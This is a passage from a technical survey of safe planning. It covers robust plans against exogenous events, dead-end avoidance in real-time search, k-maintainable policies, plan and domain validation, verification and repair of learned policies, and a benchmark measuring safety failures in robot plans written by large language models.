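Chrpa and colleagues compared this procedure with two forms of plain replanning, in which the agent ignores possible events until they occur. They also included a method that the same three researchers had published in 2017, which assigns each state a number for how far it is from a dead end. If the next action would lead to a state with a value below 2, the agent heads for the closest safe state and plans again from there. Each method had 100 runs on each of six problems per domain. The table gives the lowest and highest number of successful runs:

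| Method | Underwater vehicle | Shrinking platforms |
|---|---|---|
| replan when the next action is impossible | 49–98 | 1–24 |
| replan after every event | 47–93 | 0–15 |
| 2017 danger measure | 80–100 | 83–100 |
| robust plans between safe states | 100 | 100 |

Replanning more often did not help on the platforms, because the agent may already be trapped by the time an event makes a new plan necessary. Using the danger measure avoided most deaths but led to long detours. On the first platform problem, it required 61 actions on average, compared with 29 for the new procedure, and on the last it required 112, compared with 16. PRP, a leading FOND planner, solved only one of the twelve problems within half an hour, taking more than 16 minutes.

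Chrpa and colleagues' argument that the agent always returns to an event-safe state shows that it survives in any domain that fits their assumptions. The only evidence that it also reaches the goal is the perfect score in experiments on two domains where safe states lie close together. If the agent had to cross three shrinking platforms in a row, it would wait on solid ground forever. A cautious policy can cross them by stepping onto the first platform, waiting until the other two are large enough, and stepping back if the first becomes small. Someone also has to tell the planner which states are safe, and a wrong entry in that list would invalidate the survival guarantee.

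### When several events can happen between two actions

Chrpa and Karpas (2024), in *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, drop the turn-taking assumption because real actions and events take different amounts of time. They let any finite sequence of events occur between two actions. This changes which plans are robust. A large platform can become medium, become small and disappear before the agent takes its next step, so no robust plan can cross even one platform. In the underwater domain, plans that stay out of the ships' lanes are still robust.

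Chrpa and Karpas verify a plan by searching for a way that events could make it fail. They build a classical planning problem whose actions are the events and the plan's own actions, with the plan's actions kept in their original order. The goal of this problem is to make some action's precondition, or the original goal, false when it has to be true. The plan is robust exactly when this problem has no solution. They prove that deciding whether a plan is robust is PSPACE-complete, as hard as classical planning. Their faster test runs in polynomial time by ignoring what events delete, but it is incomplete for the same reason as the 2020 test.

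*Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature*, a 2026 follow-up by Chrpa and Karpas, closes that gap. It describes states by variables with several possible values, such as a ship's position. A variable is affected at some point in the plan if events can give it more than one value there. The plan is robust exactly when neither the goal nor any action requires a particular value of a variable that is affected at that point. Checking one variable is again PSPACE-complete, but many checks are unnecessary. For example, if the latest action does not help make any event possible, it cannot make a new variable affected. In the paper's illustration, a ship with three units of fuel cannot reach the bottom row of the grid, so the new method finds the route along that row, which the older test rejects. The method can also find an optimal robust plan or show that no robust plan exists.

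An agent can execute a robust plan without observing the world, and people can read such a plan more easily than a policy. However, a robust plan cannot include any form of waiting for the right moment. Chrpa and Karpas (2024), in *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature*, study a compromise that keeps the fixed order of actions but gives each action a condition to wait for, such as the ship having left the lane. *On Generating Robust Plans and Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature*, also by Chrpa and Karpas, covers how to produce such strategies automatically. Waiting does not help with the shrinking platforms if any number of events can follow an action, because even a large platform may disappear once the agent is on it.

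### Keeping a way back to safety in real time

An agent in an event-safe state has time to work out its next plan, but a fast-moving car has to choose its next action while the current one is still under way. Real-time search therefore explores only as many states as the time allows. A standard method, LSS-LRTA*, explores around the current state and ranks each state by the cost of reaching it plus an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. The agent then moves towards the best state on the edge of the explored area. If a dead end lies just beyond that edge, the agent may enter it.

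*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) relies on a user-supplied test that marks some states as safe, meaning that the goal is probably reachable from them. One of the paper's two experimental domains is a racetrack, where a state is safe if the car is standing still. The other is a grid full of moving obstacles, where a state is safe if the agent is in a bunker. The obstacles follow known paths, so the world changes by itself but predictably. Chrpa and colleagues adopted this idea of safe states and defined it more strictly.

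The user also supplies a function *d*_safe, which estimates how many steps a state is from the nearest safe one. On the racetrack, the car can change its speed in each direction by one unit per step, so *d*_safe is the larger of its two speeds. A car moving 4 cells across and 2 cells up per step has a *d*_safe of 4. On the grid, *d*_safe is the distance to the nearest bunker.

Their algorithm, SafeRTS, divides its time between two searches. It first expands ten states toward the goal. It then searches from the most promising state on the edge for a safe state, always trying the state with the lowest *d*_safe next, for up to ten expansions. If it finds one, every state on the way there has a known escape route, and so do all the explored states that lead to it. If it does not, it doubles the allowance for the next round, to limit the time wasted on a state that may have no escape. When time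 runs out, the agent heads for the best state on the edge, but only as far as the last state on the path with a known escape route. If no such state exists, it stays where it is, provided the domain allows this.

Cserna and colleagues prove that SafeRTS keeps the agent safe and eventually reaches the goal under six conditions:

- the number of states is finite;
- the estimate of the remaining cost is never too high, and is consistent from one state to the next;
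- every action costs at least some fixed positive amount;
- the start and the goal are safe states;
- the goal is reachable from every safe state;
- in every safe state, some action leaves the state unchanged.

The racetrack meets these conditions, but the obstacle grid does not, because some runs start in danger and obstacles might block the goal indefinitely. Some such conditions are unavoidable. For example, a road might fork into one branch that leads to the goal and another that leads to a dead end, with the two looking identical for farther than the search can reach. Whatever rule an algorithm uses to choose a branch, the goal could be on the other one.

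In the experiments, LSS-LRTA* crashed in a significant fraction of runs even when it could expand 1,000 states per action. SafeRTS never failed in either domain when it committed to several actions at a time. On the grid, it reached the goal almost as fast as a search given unlimited planning time that was not counted. The tested version differs slightly from the one in the proofs. The proofs require the agent to move to a safe state that the search has expanded, while the experiments had it head for the best state on the edge of the search because this performed slightly better.

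In *Safe Temporal Planning for Urban Driving*, Cserna and colleagues also adapt the method to driving. The planner first looks for a fast, comfortable trajectory and then for a way to stop from the trajectory's last state. If it finds none, it goes back one state and tries again. They report much shorter planning times and higher average speeds than with a planner that includes the stop in its search from the beginning.

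### Proving safety after exploring

SafeRTS does some of its searching for escape routes from states that are no longer on the edge of the explored area when the agent has to move. Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019), in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, prove that finishing exploration before looking for escape routes never requires expanding more states. An unknown escape route from inside the explored area must pass through its edge, so searching from the edge is always shorter. An escape route found there also serves every earlier state on the path. Their new scheme, RTFS, follows this order and also remembers dead ends. If a search covers every state reachable from a given state and finds none that is safe, all those states are dead ends and the planner need not visit them again. Remembering dead ends saved between 0.5% and 2.5% of the work, too little to improve the results measurably.

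Airspace is a new test domain where an aircraft flies faster the higher it goes but meets obstacles above altitude 1. RTFS reached higher average speeds there than SafeRTS. Its speed doubled in one set of tests when it used a different search towards the goal and reserved 90% of its time for finding escape routes. On the racetrack, SafeRTS often reached the goal sooner, even though RTFS was better at proving the most promising state safe. The theorem is about the work needed to find escape routes, and a planner that finds them more efficiently can still follow a misleading estimate of the distance to the goal. No planner hit a dead end in these tests, so the results don't show which one is safer.

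### Returning within *k* steps

Some conditions cannot hold all the time. A cleaner cannot keep a room clean while people are using it, and cannot even promise that it will be clean eventually if they never leave. Baral and Eiter (2004) use this example in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies* to motivate a weaker guarantee, that if nobody interferes for *k* steps, the room will be clean within those steps. They note that Edsger Dijkstra described the same idea for distributed computer systems in 1974 and called it self-stabilisation.

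Baral, Eiter and colleagues (2008), in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, give the full definition. Let E be the set of desired states and π a policy. Let C be the set of all states that the policy's actions and the events can produce from the starting states, in any order and with any number of events between two actions. Let Unfold_k(*s*, π) be the set of state sequences that start at *s* and follow π without any events, either for *k* actions or until π has no further action. Then π *k*-maintains E if

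for every *s* ∈ C, every sequence in Unfold_k(*s*, π) contains a state in E.

Because C includes every state that events can cause, the guarantee still holds if a disturbance interrupts a recovery. The agent ends up in another state in C, and the count of *k* starts again. If events can carry the agent to a state with no way back, the policy fails for every *k*. In the windy depot, a policy that ever steps onto the ledge cannot maintain "the robot is at D", because the slope would be in C.

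An example from Baral and colleagues shows the case *k* = 2. An agent looks after two buffers that hold up to three objects each. New objects arrive in the first buffer at unpredictable times. The agent can move an object from the first buffer to the second, or process an object in the second, which removes it. Write ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ for *i* objects in the first buffer and *j* in the second, and let E contain all states with *i* ≤ 2. The policy is to move an object whenever the second buffer has room and otherwise to process one. Starting from ⟨0, 0⟩, the agent can reach four states outside E:

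| State | What the policy does | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨3, 0⟩ | move, giving ⟨2, 1⟩ | 1 |
| ⟨3, 1⟩ | move, giving ⟨2, 2⟩ | 1 |
| ⟨3, 2⟩ | move, giving ⟨2, 3⟩ | 1 |
| ⟨3, 3⟩ | process, giving ⟨3, 2⟩, then move, giving ⟨2, 3⟩ | 2 |

The policy therefore 2-maintains E. No policy achieves *k* = 1. A policy with *k* = 1 would have to move an object immediately in each of the first three states, and if a new object arrived after every move, the buffers would reach ⟨3, 3⟩, where the only possible action is to process.

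Events cannot interrupt the recovery here because a full buffer accepts no new objects, but they can if E requires the first buffer to be empty. The same policy then needs up to six actions, three to process and three to move. If an object arrives every time the agent is about to finish, the system can cycle through ⟨1, 2⟩, ⟨2, 2⟩ and ⟨1, 3⟩ forever. The policy still 6-maintains E, because the definition requires it to reach E only when the agent gets six undisturbed steps.

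Baral and Eiter find a suitable policy by exclusion. In the simplest case, where every action has one outcome, they use these rules:

- A state outside E is not within 0 actions of E.
- If none of the agent's actions leads to a state within *i* − 1 actions of E, a state outside E is not within *i* actions.
- If an event can lead from a state to one that is not within *k* actions, the first state is ruled out as well.

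If the rules exclude a starting state, no policy exists. Otherwise, in each remaining state outside E, the agent can take any action that brings it closer to E.

This takes polynomial time in the number of states, and linear time if *k* has a fixed upper limit. Baral and Eiter prove that the problem is PTIME-complete when the input lists every state, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. When the input describes states by facts, as planning domains do, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, and any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, since *n* facts can describe 2ⁿ states.

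### When a short distance misleads

The four numbers in these methods measure different things, and a low value is good news for only some of them:

| Measure | What it counts | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| *d*_safe in SafeRTS | estimated steps to the nearest safe state | an escape is close |
| the 2017 danger measure | distance to a dead end | danger is close |
| the unsafeness limit *d* | unsafe actions in a row in a plan | the agent is seldom exposed for long |
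| *k* in *k*-maintainability | undisturbed actions needed to return to a desired state | recovery is fast |

A low *d*_safe can be wrong because the estimate leaves out obstacles. In Airspace it is the altitude minus 1, the number of descents to altitude 1, the highest layer without obstacles. Cserna, Gall and Ruml measured how this compares with the truth:

| Altitude | *d*_safe | Average steps actually needed | Share of states with any escape |
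|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 95% |
| 10 | 9 | 14 | 70% |
| 15 | 14 | 25 | 35% |
| 19 | 18 | 32 | 6% |

SafeRTS tolerates these errors because it uses *d*_safe only to guide its search, and relies on an escape route only after finding one. A planner that treated any state with a *d*_safe below 15 as safe would misclassify most states at altitude 15.

Even an exact distance to safety can understate the danger when events are possible. On the windy ledge, the robot is one step from the depot, but the wind can blow before the robot takes that step. The distance to a dead end can overstate the danger because it ignores how quickly the agent can leave. A large shrinking platform is exactly at the threshold of the 2017 measure, which Chrpa and colleagues blame for the measure's long detours, but an agent there is in no danger if its next step takes it to solid ground.

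An unsafeness limit of 1 means that the agent never takes two unsafe actions in a row, but a single unsafe action is enough for a collision if a ship is in the next cell. Chrpa and colleagues therefore use the limit only to find a promising route, and test each stretch for robustness before the agent enters it. Similarly, a small *k* means little unless we know how often events occur, because an agent that needs two undisturbed steps to recover may never do so if an event disturbs it after every step.

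An agent about to leave a safe state can usefully compare the time it needs to reach the next safe state with the time events need to cut it off. The underwater vehicle can enter the first lane because it needs five steps to cross and the ship needs eight to cut it off. If the ship were four steps away, the crossing would fail the test.

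## Checking plans, planning domains and learned policies

Plan validation checks a finished plan without needing to know how the planner found it. The checker starts in the initial state and goes through the actions in order. For each one, it confirms that the preconditions are true, works out the next state and tests that state against the safety condition. After the last action, it tests whether the final state meets the goal.

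### One plan

A plan with *n* actions passes through *n* + 1 states, so the work of checking it grows in proportion to its length. The work also depends on the size of the action descriptions and the safety condition, but not on how many states the whole problem has. For "ledge, back, corridor, walk", the checker visits D, L, D, C and G, finds that none of them is the pit, and does not check the locked room. Validation is slow only when the plan is very long, which can happen because even the shortest plan for a problem with *m* facts may need exponentially many actions in *m*.

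A validator is a program and may contain mistakes of its own. Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Actions You Can Handle*, therefore turn a plan into a proof that a computer can check. They use Agda, a programming language in which a type can express a theorem and any program of that type is a proof of it. Their proofs need only two rules:

- An empty plan is correct if the current state satisfies the goal.
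- A plan that begins with action *a* is correct if the current state satisfies *a*'s preconditions and the rest of the plan is correct from the state that *a* produces.

In their example, a taxi takes one passenger from place 3 to place 1, a second taxi drives from place 1 to place 2, and the first taxi then takes another passenger from place 1 to place 3. The proof uses the second rule three times and the first rule once. It confirms, for instance, that the first taxi is at place 1 when its second passenger gets in.

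Such a proof covers safety to the extent that the modeller has written safety into the preconditions. Hill and colleagues mention a robot arm that may rotate only if nothing is in the way. In the depot, a modeller could give "cross" the precondition that a handrail is fitted. The plan "ledge, cross" could then be proved correct only if the initial state included a handrail. If the modeller leaves out this precondition and assumes that crossing always succeeds, the plan can be proved correct without one.

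Hill and colleagues also want to check properties that the planner cannot or should not handle. Some are hard to express as preconditions, such as a fair division of work among all the taxis. Others depend on information that arrives only during execution, such as how much fuel a journey has actually used. Still others hold in almost every plan, so building them into the planning problem would slow the search for little benefit. To check all of these, they extend the function that carries out each action so that it accepts an action only with a proof that the extra property holds. The check can run in a simulation beforehand or alongside the real execution. They leave open what the agent should do when the check blocks its next action, and stopping is not always safe, for instance on the windy ledge.

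### Every plan for one goal

Validating one plan gives no information about the next plan the planner may produce from the same domain. To check all the plans it may produce, engineers often use a model checker, a program that searches a system's states for a counterexample, which is a sequence of states that breaks a given property.

Shrinah and Eder illustrate this problem with a microwave oven that must never enter an error state. The model checker returns the counterexample "start oven", taken with the door open, but this sequence doesn't achieve the planner's goal of heating food. The plan "close door, start oven" does, without entering an error state. They find the same problem in a published analysis by Smith and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a planner might schedule fewer than five data-producing activities. The model checker found a schedule with only four, because the data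 buffer was full and the two activities that could have emptied it had already run. Since the planner's goal was to schedule five, it would never have returned that schedule.

Shrinah and Eder therefore accept a sequence of actions as a valid counterexample only if

- it breaks the safety property,
- it reaches the planning goal from the given initial state, and
- no shorter plan remains when one leaves out some of its actions.

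The last condition excludes plans that break the property only through actions that the goal did not need.

An ordinary model checker can look for these counterexamples after two changes. Let *p* be the safety property and *g* the goal, and let F mean "at some point". Instead of *p*, the model checker receives the property

¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*),

which is false only for a sequence that both breaks *p* and reaches *g*. Every action also gets the extra precondition ¬*g*, so that nothing can happen after the goal. A planner that supports PDDL3 constraints can do the same job if someone gives it the negated property as a constraint and asks for a plan. If it searches completely and finds none, the domain is safe for that goal.

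Shrinah and Eder tested both methods on a domain about cave diving. A diver uses one tank of oxygen for each swim and each photograph, and must never be away from the entrance without a full tank in hand or nearby. The goal is to photograph a certain place and return to the surface. They ran four checks:

| Check | Counterexample found |
|---|---|
| Safety property alone | The diver swims in with one tank and is stranded. |
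| Property and photograph, without the return | The diver swims in with two tanks, takes the photograph and is stranded. |
| Property and full goal, with actions allowed after the goal | The diver completes the mission, goes back in and is stranded. |
| Property and full goal, with no actions after the goal | None |

Shrinah and Eder regard the first three results as false alarms. This is least convincing for the second, because that plan does achieve its goal. They argue that a goal must include the return to the surface to be legitimate in this domain. But nothing in the domain prevents someone from entering a goal without it, and a planner given that goal could produce a plan in which the diver drowns. An engineer would probably want to know that the diver's survival depends on how the goal is worded.

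The method also differs slightly from the definition, because the precondition ¬*g* removes plans that continue after the goal but not plans that take a detour before it. Suppose the far end of the depot's ledge is closed off and the property is "never on the ledge". The only plan without unnecessary actions is "corridor, walk", which is safe. The model checker can still report "ledge, back, corridor, walk", which breaks the property and then reaches the goal. A reported counterexample may therefore still be false by Shrinah and Eder's own definition. A result of "no counterexample" is more dependable, and covers every plan that stops on first reaching the goal, with or without detours.

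Each result from this method applies to only one initial state and one goal. Every new goal needs a new check, and ten facts that may each appear in a goal give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible goals. Shrinah and Eder expect the number to be manageable in practice, since planning goals usually involve only a few types of fact. They also note that the unrestricted methods do not cover a domain in full generality, because those methods also need a fixed initial state and a fixed set of objects.

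The effect on computing effort is mixed. When a violation was closer to the start than the goal was, the new method examined more states than an ordinary check, because it had to keep searching from the violation to the goal. When there was no violation, the model checker Spin examined fewer states, because it did not search beyond the goal. On the same kind of problem, the planner MIPS-XXL examined more states once the goal was more than three steps away, because the added constraint made its model larger.

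In the worst case, checking all the plans for a goal is exactly as hard as planning. To find an unsafe plan, one can add an action "note violation", which is possible only in states that break the property and makes a new fact, "violated", true. With "violated" added to the goal, the problem has a solution exactly when some plan breaks the property. Conversely, if a planning problem is given a property that is already false at the start, every plan breaks it, so finding an unsafe plan means finding any plan. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so this check is too. All known algorithms for such problems can take time exponential in the number of facts, whereas validating a single plan takes time proportional to its length.

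### Proving a learned policy safe

Many recent policies come from machine learning. A neural network takes the current state as a list of numbers and returns a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Training usually rewards the network for reaching the goal and penalises it for failures, but this does not guarantee that the policy is safe. A proof of safety has to cover every state the policy can lead to, and those states are hard to determine from the network's weights.

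Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), group states instead of listing them. They use a set of yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, such as "the speed is at most 3". All states that satisfy the same predicates form one group, called an abstract state. Abstract state A has a transition to B if the policy's chosen action in at least one real state in A can lead to a real state in B. Every real run has a matching abstract run, so the policy is safe if no abstract run reaches an abstract state that contains a fail state.

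To decide whether a transition exists, the method calls a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of constraints. The constraints include a description of the whole network, so each call takes a lot of computation, but it covers only one decision. The main alternative, bounded model checking, describes a sequence of steps at once and needs a separate copy of the network for each step.

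The abstraction can also contain runs that match no real run. Suppose a robot moves along ten cells numbered 0 to 9, with a pit in cell 9. It starts in cell 0 and can step one cell to the right, wait, or jump into cell 9. Its network's policy is to step in cells 0 to 5, wait in cells 6 and 7, and jump in cell 8. The policy is safe because the robot never gets past cell 6, even though it would jump into the pit from cell 8.

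The single predicate "in cell 9" divides the cells into two groups, cells 0 to 8 and cell 9. The solver finds a transition from the first group to the second because the network selects a jump in cell 8, so the abstract run "jump" leads into the pit. A jump from the robot's starting cell, cell 0, would also land in the pit, but the network does not select a jump in cell 0. The run is spurious, meaning that it exists only because cells 0 and 8 are in the same group.

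*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) gives a method that uses such failures to choose better predicates automatically. The method compares cell 0, where the network did not choose the action, with cell 8, where it would have, and adds the predicate "below cell 8". The groups are now cells 0 to 7, cell 8 and cell 9. No action the network chooses leads out of the first group, so the proof is complete. A simpler rule in the same paper separates only the state where the network did not choose the action from all others. In this example it would separate cell 0, then cell 1, and so on up to cell 6, taking seven rounds instead of one.

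The number of predicates strongly affects the running time. With few predicates, each group is large and the solver has to reason about the network's behaviour over a wide range of inputs, but adding predicates can make the number of groups grow exponentially. In the 2022 experiments, where the researchers supplied the predicates by hand, the method worked well only with a moderate number of them. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises this manual step, which the automatic method removes. The review's other criticisms still apply, namely that the method needs the network's full internal description and a formal model of the problem, and that most of its speed-ups work only for networks built from one common kind of unit.

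Vinzent and colleagues compared the automatic method with nuXmv, a leading model checker, on the benchmark problems from 2022, after encoding the network in nuXmv's input language. nuXmv was sometimes better at finding unsafe runs, but only their method proved any policy safe. Each proof holds for one set of starting states, so the method must be run again for a different set.

These proofs don't account for probabilities. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) checks whether the probability of ever reaching a fail state stays below a chosen limit. In the depot, the policy "ledge, cross" ends in the pit with probability 0.05, so it passes with a limit of 0.1 and fails with a limit of 0.01. Where the model allows several outcomes without giving their probabilities, the method assumes the worst one.

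A counterexample is now a collection of abstract runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit, so it can be spurious in new ways. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the method finds two unsafe runs with probability 0.03 each, which together exceed the limit. If the two runs begin in different starting states, no real starting state has a risk above 0.03 from these two runs. The method must then add predicates that separate the starting states. By repeating the check with different limits, it can also compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure. In the experiments it found useful bounds, while existing probabilistic model checkers solved almost nothing. The comparison used straightforward encodings of the network for those model checkers, so a more careful encoding might narrow the gap.

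### Finding the decision at fault

A proof attempt can run out of time or memory, and a verdict of "unsafe" does not show which decision to change. Jain and colleagues developed a testing procedure that looks for specific bad decisions. It has three stages:

1. Find a run of the policy that ends in a fail state.
2. Determine which states on that run were still safe.
3. Find the decision that led out of the safe states.

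For the first stage, running the policy many times is inefficient if the policy is fairly good. The procedure therefore chooses the outcomes of actions itself, favouring those that look closest to failure. It estimates closeness from the fail condition. For example, if failure means a position of at least 10 and the truck is at 7, the estimate is 3. It adds the estimates for parts of the condition joined by "and", and takes the smallest for parts joined by "or". When several outcomes look equally close, it can look further ahead. Choosing outcomes this way found many more unsafe runs than choosing them at random, although no version found any in the block-stacking problems. Unlimited lookahead found the most but took by far the most time.

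The second stage needs an algorithm that decides whether a state is safe, such as TarjanSafe. With U as the unsafe region, the third stage looks for a fault, which is a state *s* and the policy's action π(*s*) such that

*s* ∉ U and γ(*s*, π(*s*)) ∩ U ≠ ∅.

In the depot, let the policy be "ledge" at D, "cross" at L and "walk" at C. A test finds the run D, L, S, P. The procedure then works backwards along it, so that it can reuse what it has learned about later states:

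| State | Policy's action | Is the state safe? | Is the decision a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | slide | no, sliding is the only action | no, failure is already unavoidable |
| L | cross | yes, the robot can take "back" | yes, "cross" can lead to S |
| D | ledge | yes | no, "ledge" leads only to L, which is safe |

The fault is (L, "cross"). The policy is also unsafe from D, since a robot that starts there may end in the pit, so Jain and colleagues call both D and L bugs. The distinction between faults and bugs matters on long runs. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the policy was also unsafe at the corner it turned 27 steps earlier, but changing how the car took that corner would not fix the acceleration.

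Jain and colleagues also measure how far a policy is from a safe one. They count how many times a safe alternative has to depart from the policy's choices, using the run with the most departures. From D, one departure is enough, because a robot that takes "corridor" can then follow the policy to G. From L, the robot needs two: it has to take "back" to D, and then "corridor", because the policy would send it onto the ledge again. Limiting the number of departures to one or two did not speed up the identification of bugs, and many were missed.

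In tests of neural policies on the benchmarks described earlier, TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. An unsafe run that starts in a safe state must contain a fault, so in the remaining cases either the run started in the unsafe region or the analysis did not finish.

### What testing can establish

One unsafe run proves that a policy is unsafe in the model, but a thousand safe runs do not prove that it is safe. If each attempt at "cross" fails with probability 0.05, 50 random tests all succeed with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With a failure rate of one in a million, 1,000 tests would almost certainly find no failures. Jain and colleagues' search avoids this weakness because it can choose an unlikely outcome as easily as a likely one. For the same reason, the share of its tests that fail does not estimate how often the policy would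 fail in use.

A formal check can also find violations without being able to prove safety if its model comes from recorded runs. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (2025) builds a graph of a policy's behaviour from past data and gives it to a model checker. The paper treats any violation found as conclusive, but it does not treat finding none as proof of safety, because the data may lack a transition that leads to failure. It therefore continues with targeted tests in states that look risky or that the data rarely covers. By contrast, Vinzent and colleagues' abstraction includes every transition that the model allows, so it can support a proof of safety.

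Cascioli and colleagues combine testing with repair and proof. Their policies are tree ensembles, which consist of many decision trees. Each tree gives every action a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose two trees score "cross" on the ledge at 0.6 and 0.5, and "back" at 0.4 and 0.3, so "cross" wins by 1.1 to 0.7. To remove the fault, the method makes the smallest change to the scores that lets another action win, here just over 0.4 in total. The new scores also apply to other states that use the same branches, so one repair can remove similar faults that no test has found, but it can also change decisions that were fine.

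The procedure then tests the repaired policy, fixes any new faults and repeats. Once testing finds no more faults, a verification program tries to prove the policy safe. If it finds an unsafe run instead, the procedure passes that run to the fault analysis. Cascioli and colleagues prove that this loop ends with a safe policy if the number of states is finite, every starting state is safe, and time and memory are unlimited. In practice, fault analysis, repair and verification can each take exponential time.

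Across 13 problem domains, with very few exceptions, the loop substantially reduced the share of starting states from which the policy was unsafe, without reducing the share from which it reached the goal. Verification proved some of the final policies safe, and in one domain it found unsafe runs that testing had missed. However, it often ran out of time, which leaves the user with a policy that has fewer known faults but no guarantee of safety.

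### Plans written by language models

Developers now also use large language models to write plans for robots. These plans are ordinary sequences of actions, so a validator can check them with little computation. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* checks such plans on a large scale with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It could achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table, but that is dangerous, and the safe choice is to put it in a drawer.

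Each task has a danger counter *d* that starts at 0. Some actions *a* have a danger condition *c*ₐ and an increment δₐ. If the plan takes such an action in a state where *c*ₐ is true, δₐ is added to *d*. A plan with *n* actions is safe if it reaches the goal and

*d*ₙ ≤ *d*_max, with *d*_max = 0.

One triggered danger is enough to fail a plan, but the formalism also allows negative increments for actions such as mopping up a spill. A plan that spilled water and then mopped it up could therefore finish at 0 and pass, even if someone might have slipped in between.

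The language model receives the actions, the goal and facts such as "a child is near the table", but not the danger conditions, so the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise an unstated danger. A developer who had the danger conditions could use them to reject an unsafe plan before the robot moved.

The main experiment tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. It measured how often a model's plan was feasible, meaning that it reached the goal, and how often it was both feasible and safe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a feasible plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous for over 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, with feasible and safe plans for about 81% of tasks. Among the five models that solved more than 90% of tasks, the share of feasible plans that were also safe ranged from 48% to 81%.

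A model that cannot plan at all scores zero on safety by this measure, so the researchers added another, safety intention. To compute it, the validator makes each action's preconditions true by force, runs the whole plan and checks whether the danger counter stays at 0. These are some of the results:

| Model | Parameters | Feasible plans | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | not published | 99.5% | 81.4% |
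| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | not published | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning | 671 billion | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without reasoning | 671 billion | 51.5% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 0.5% | 41.4% |

Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size went with 26.8 percentage points more feasible plans and 12.0 points more safe plans, but only 4.5 points more safety intention. Larger models produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans were feasible. The researchers found that the rate of safe plans is close to the feasible rate multiplied by safety intention, though this product is somewhat too high for models of middling ability. If the product were exact, the share of feasible plans that are safe would equal safety intention, but for eight of the ten models in that range the share was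 lower, at 31% to 41%.

Safety intention may appear only weakly linked to model size partly because of how the validator computes the score. The validator skips actions that do not exist in the task, so a plan containing only invented actions triggers no danger and counts as well-intentioned. If small models write many such plans, their scores are too high and the true improvement with size is steeper than measured. The researchers inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with the automatic score every time, so a large error is less likely, but a moderate one is still possible.

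Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on plan safety. It raised DeepSeek's rate of safe plans by 37.4 percentage points but lowered the rates of two Qwen3 models by 4.9 and 12.5 points. Three proprietary reasoning models had a safety intention above 70%, while no other model exceeded 57%. The researchers could not identify the cause of this gap because the proprietary models' developers publish little about training. They accessed these models in November 2025, so the percentages do not describe later versions.

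The absolute rates also depend on the choice of tasks. The researchers selected the 1,044 tasks because they were difficult for a panel of seven models, which lowers the scores. But the task descriptions contain almost nothing irrelevant, which raises them. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 unnecessary actions to 50 tasks, the rate of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 points. GPT-5-mini still produced feasible plans almost every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 points.

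Models had particular trouble with tasks where the danger was breaking a social rule, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. Such tasks made up 18% of those that every panel model solved safely and 40% of those that none solved safely, although they needed shorter plans than tasks with physical dangers.

The validator always gives the same verdict on the same plan, but that verdict can be wrong if the danger condition is flawed. A language model wrote the conditions, drawing on sources such as hospital injury records and a database of social norms, and at least one person reviewed each task that passed the automatic checks. Some of the rules are debatable. In one task, a plan fails if the robot pours cleaning fluid onto a rag before wiping a television, because the rag may drip, but passes if the robot sprays the screen directly. Someone worried about liquid running into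 the frame would reverse those verdicts.

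## When the planner's model is incomplete or wrong

Every proof in the previous sections depends on the model in the same way. The model has to include each outcome that can occur, and the specification has to name each state that should count as a failure. Let γ(*s*, *a*) be the outcomes that the model lists for an action and γ_real(*s*, *a*) the outcomes that can really occur, including changes caused by events. Let F be the fail states in the specification and F_real the states that ought to be there. A proof that a policy never enters a fail state holds in the real world if the modeller has the initial state right and

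γ_real(*s*, *a*) ⊆ γ(*s*, *a*) and F_real ⊆ F

for every state the policy can visit and the action it takes there. Each real run is then also a run in the model, so the proof covers it.

A safety proof still holds if the model includes outcomes that never occur, but a proof that the agent reaches its goal may not. If the model wrongly lists G as a possible outcome of waiting in the locked room K, the fairness assumption implies that a robot waiting there will eventually get out.

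Suppose the depot's modeller forgets that the robot can slip, so that "cross" leads only to G. A validator follows "ledge, cross" through D, L and G and accepts it. Prop-U still puts S and P in the unsafe region, but it leaves "cross" unmarked because no action at L now leads to either. A shield built from this model would therefore allow "cross". A planner that minimises cost again chooses the ledge. All these results are correct for the model, but in the real depot one crossing in twenty fails, so a robot that sets out to make 20 crossings has a 64% chance of falling before it finishes.

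*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) treats incomplete models as the normal case. The robot's model may lack objects, types of fact and effects that the true model contains. The robot guesses what is missing and acts to test its guesses, which can help it reach a goal. This method is unsuitable when a wrong guess is fatal. For example, the robot may be able to find out whether a ledge is slippery only by crossing it.

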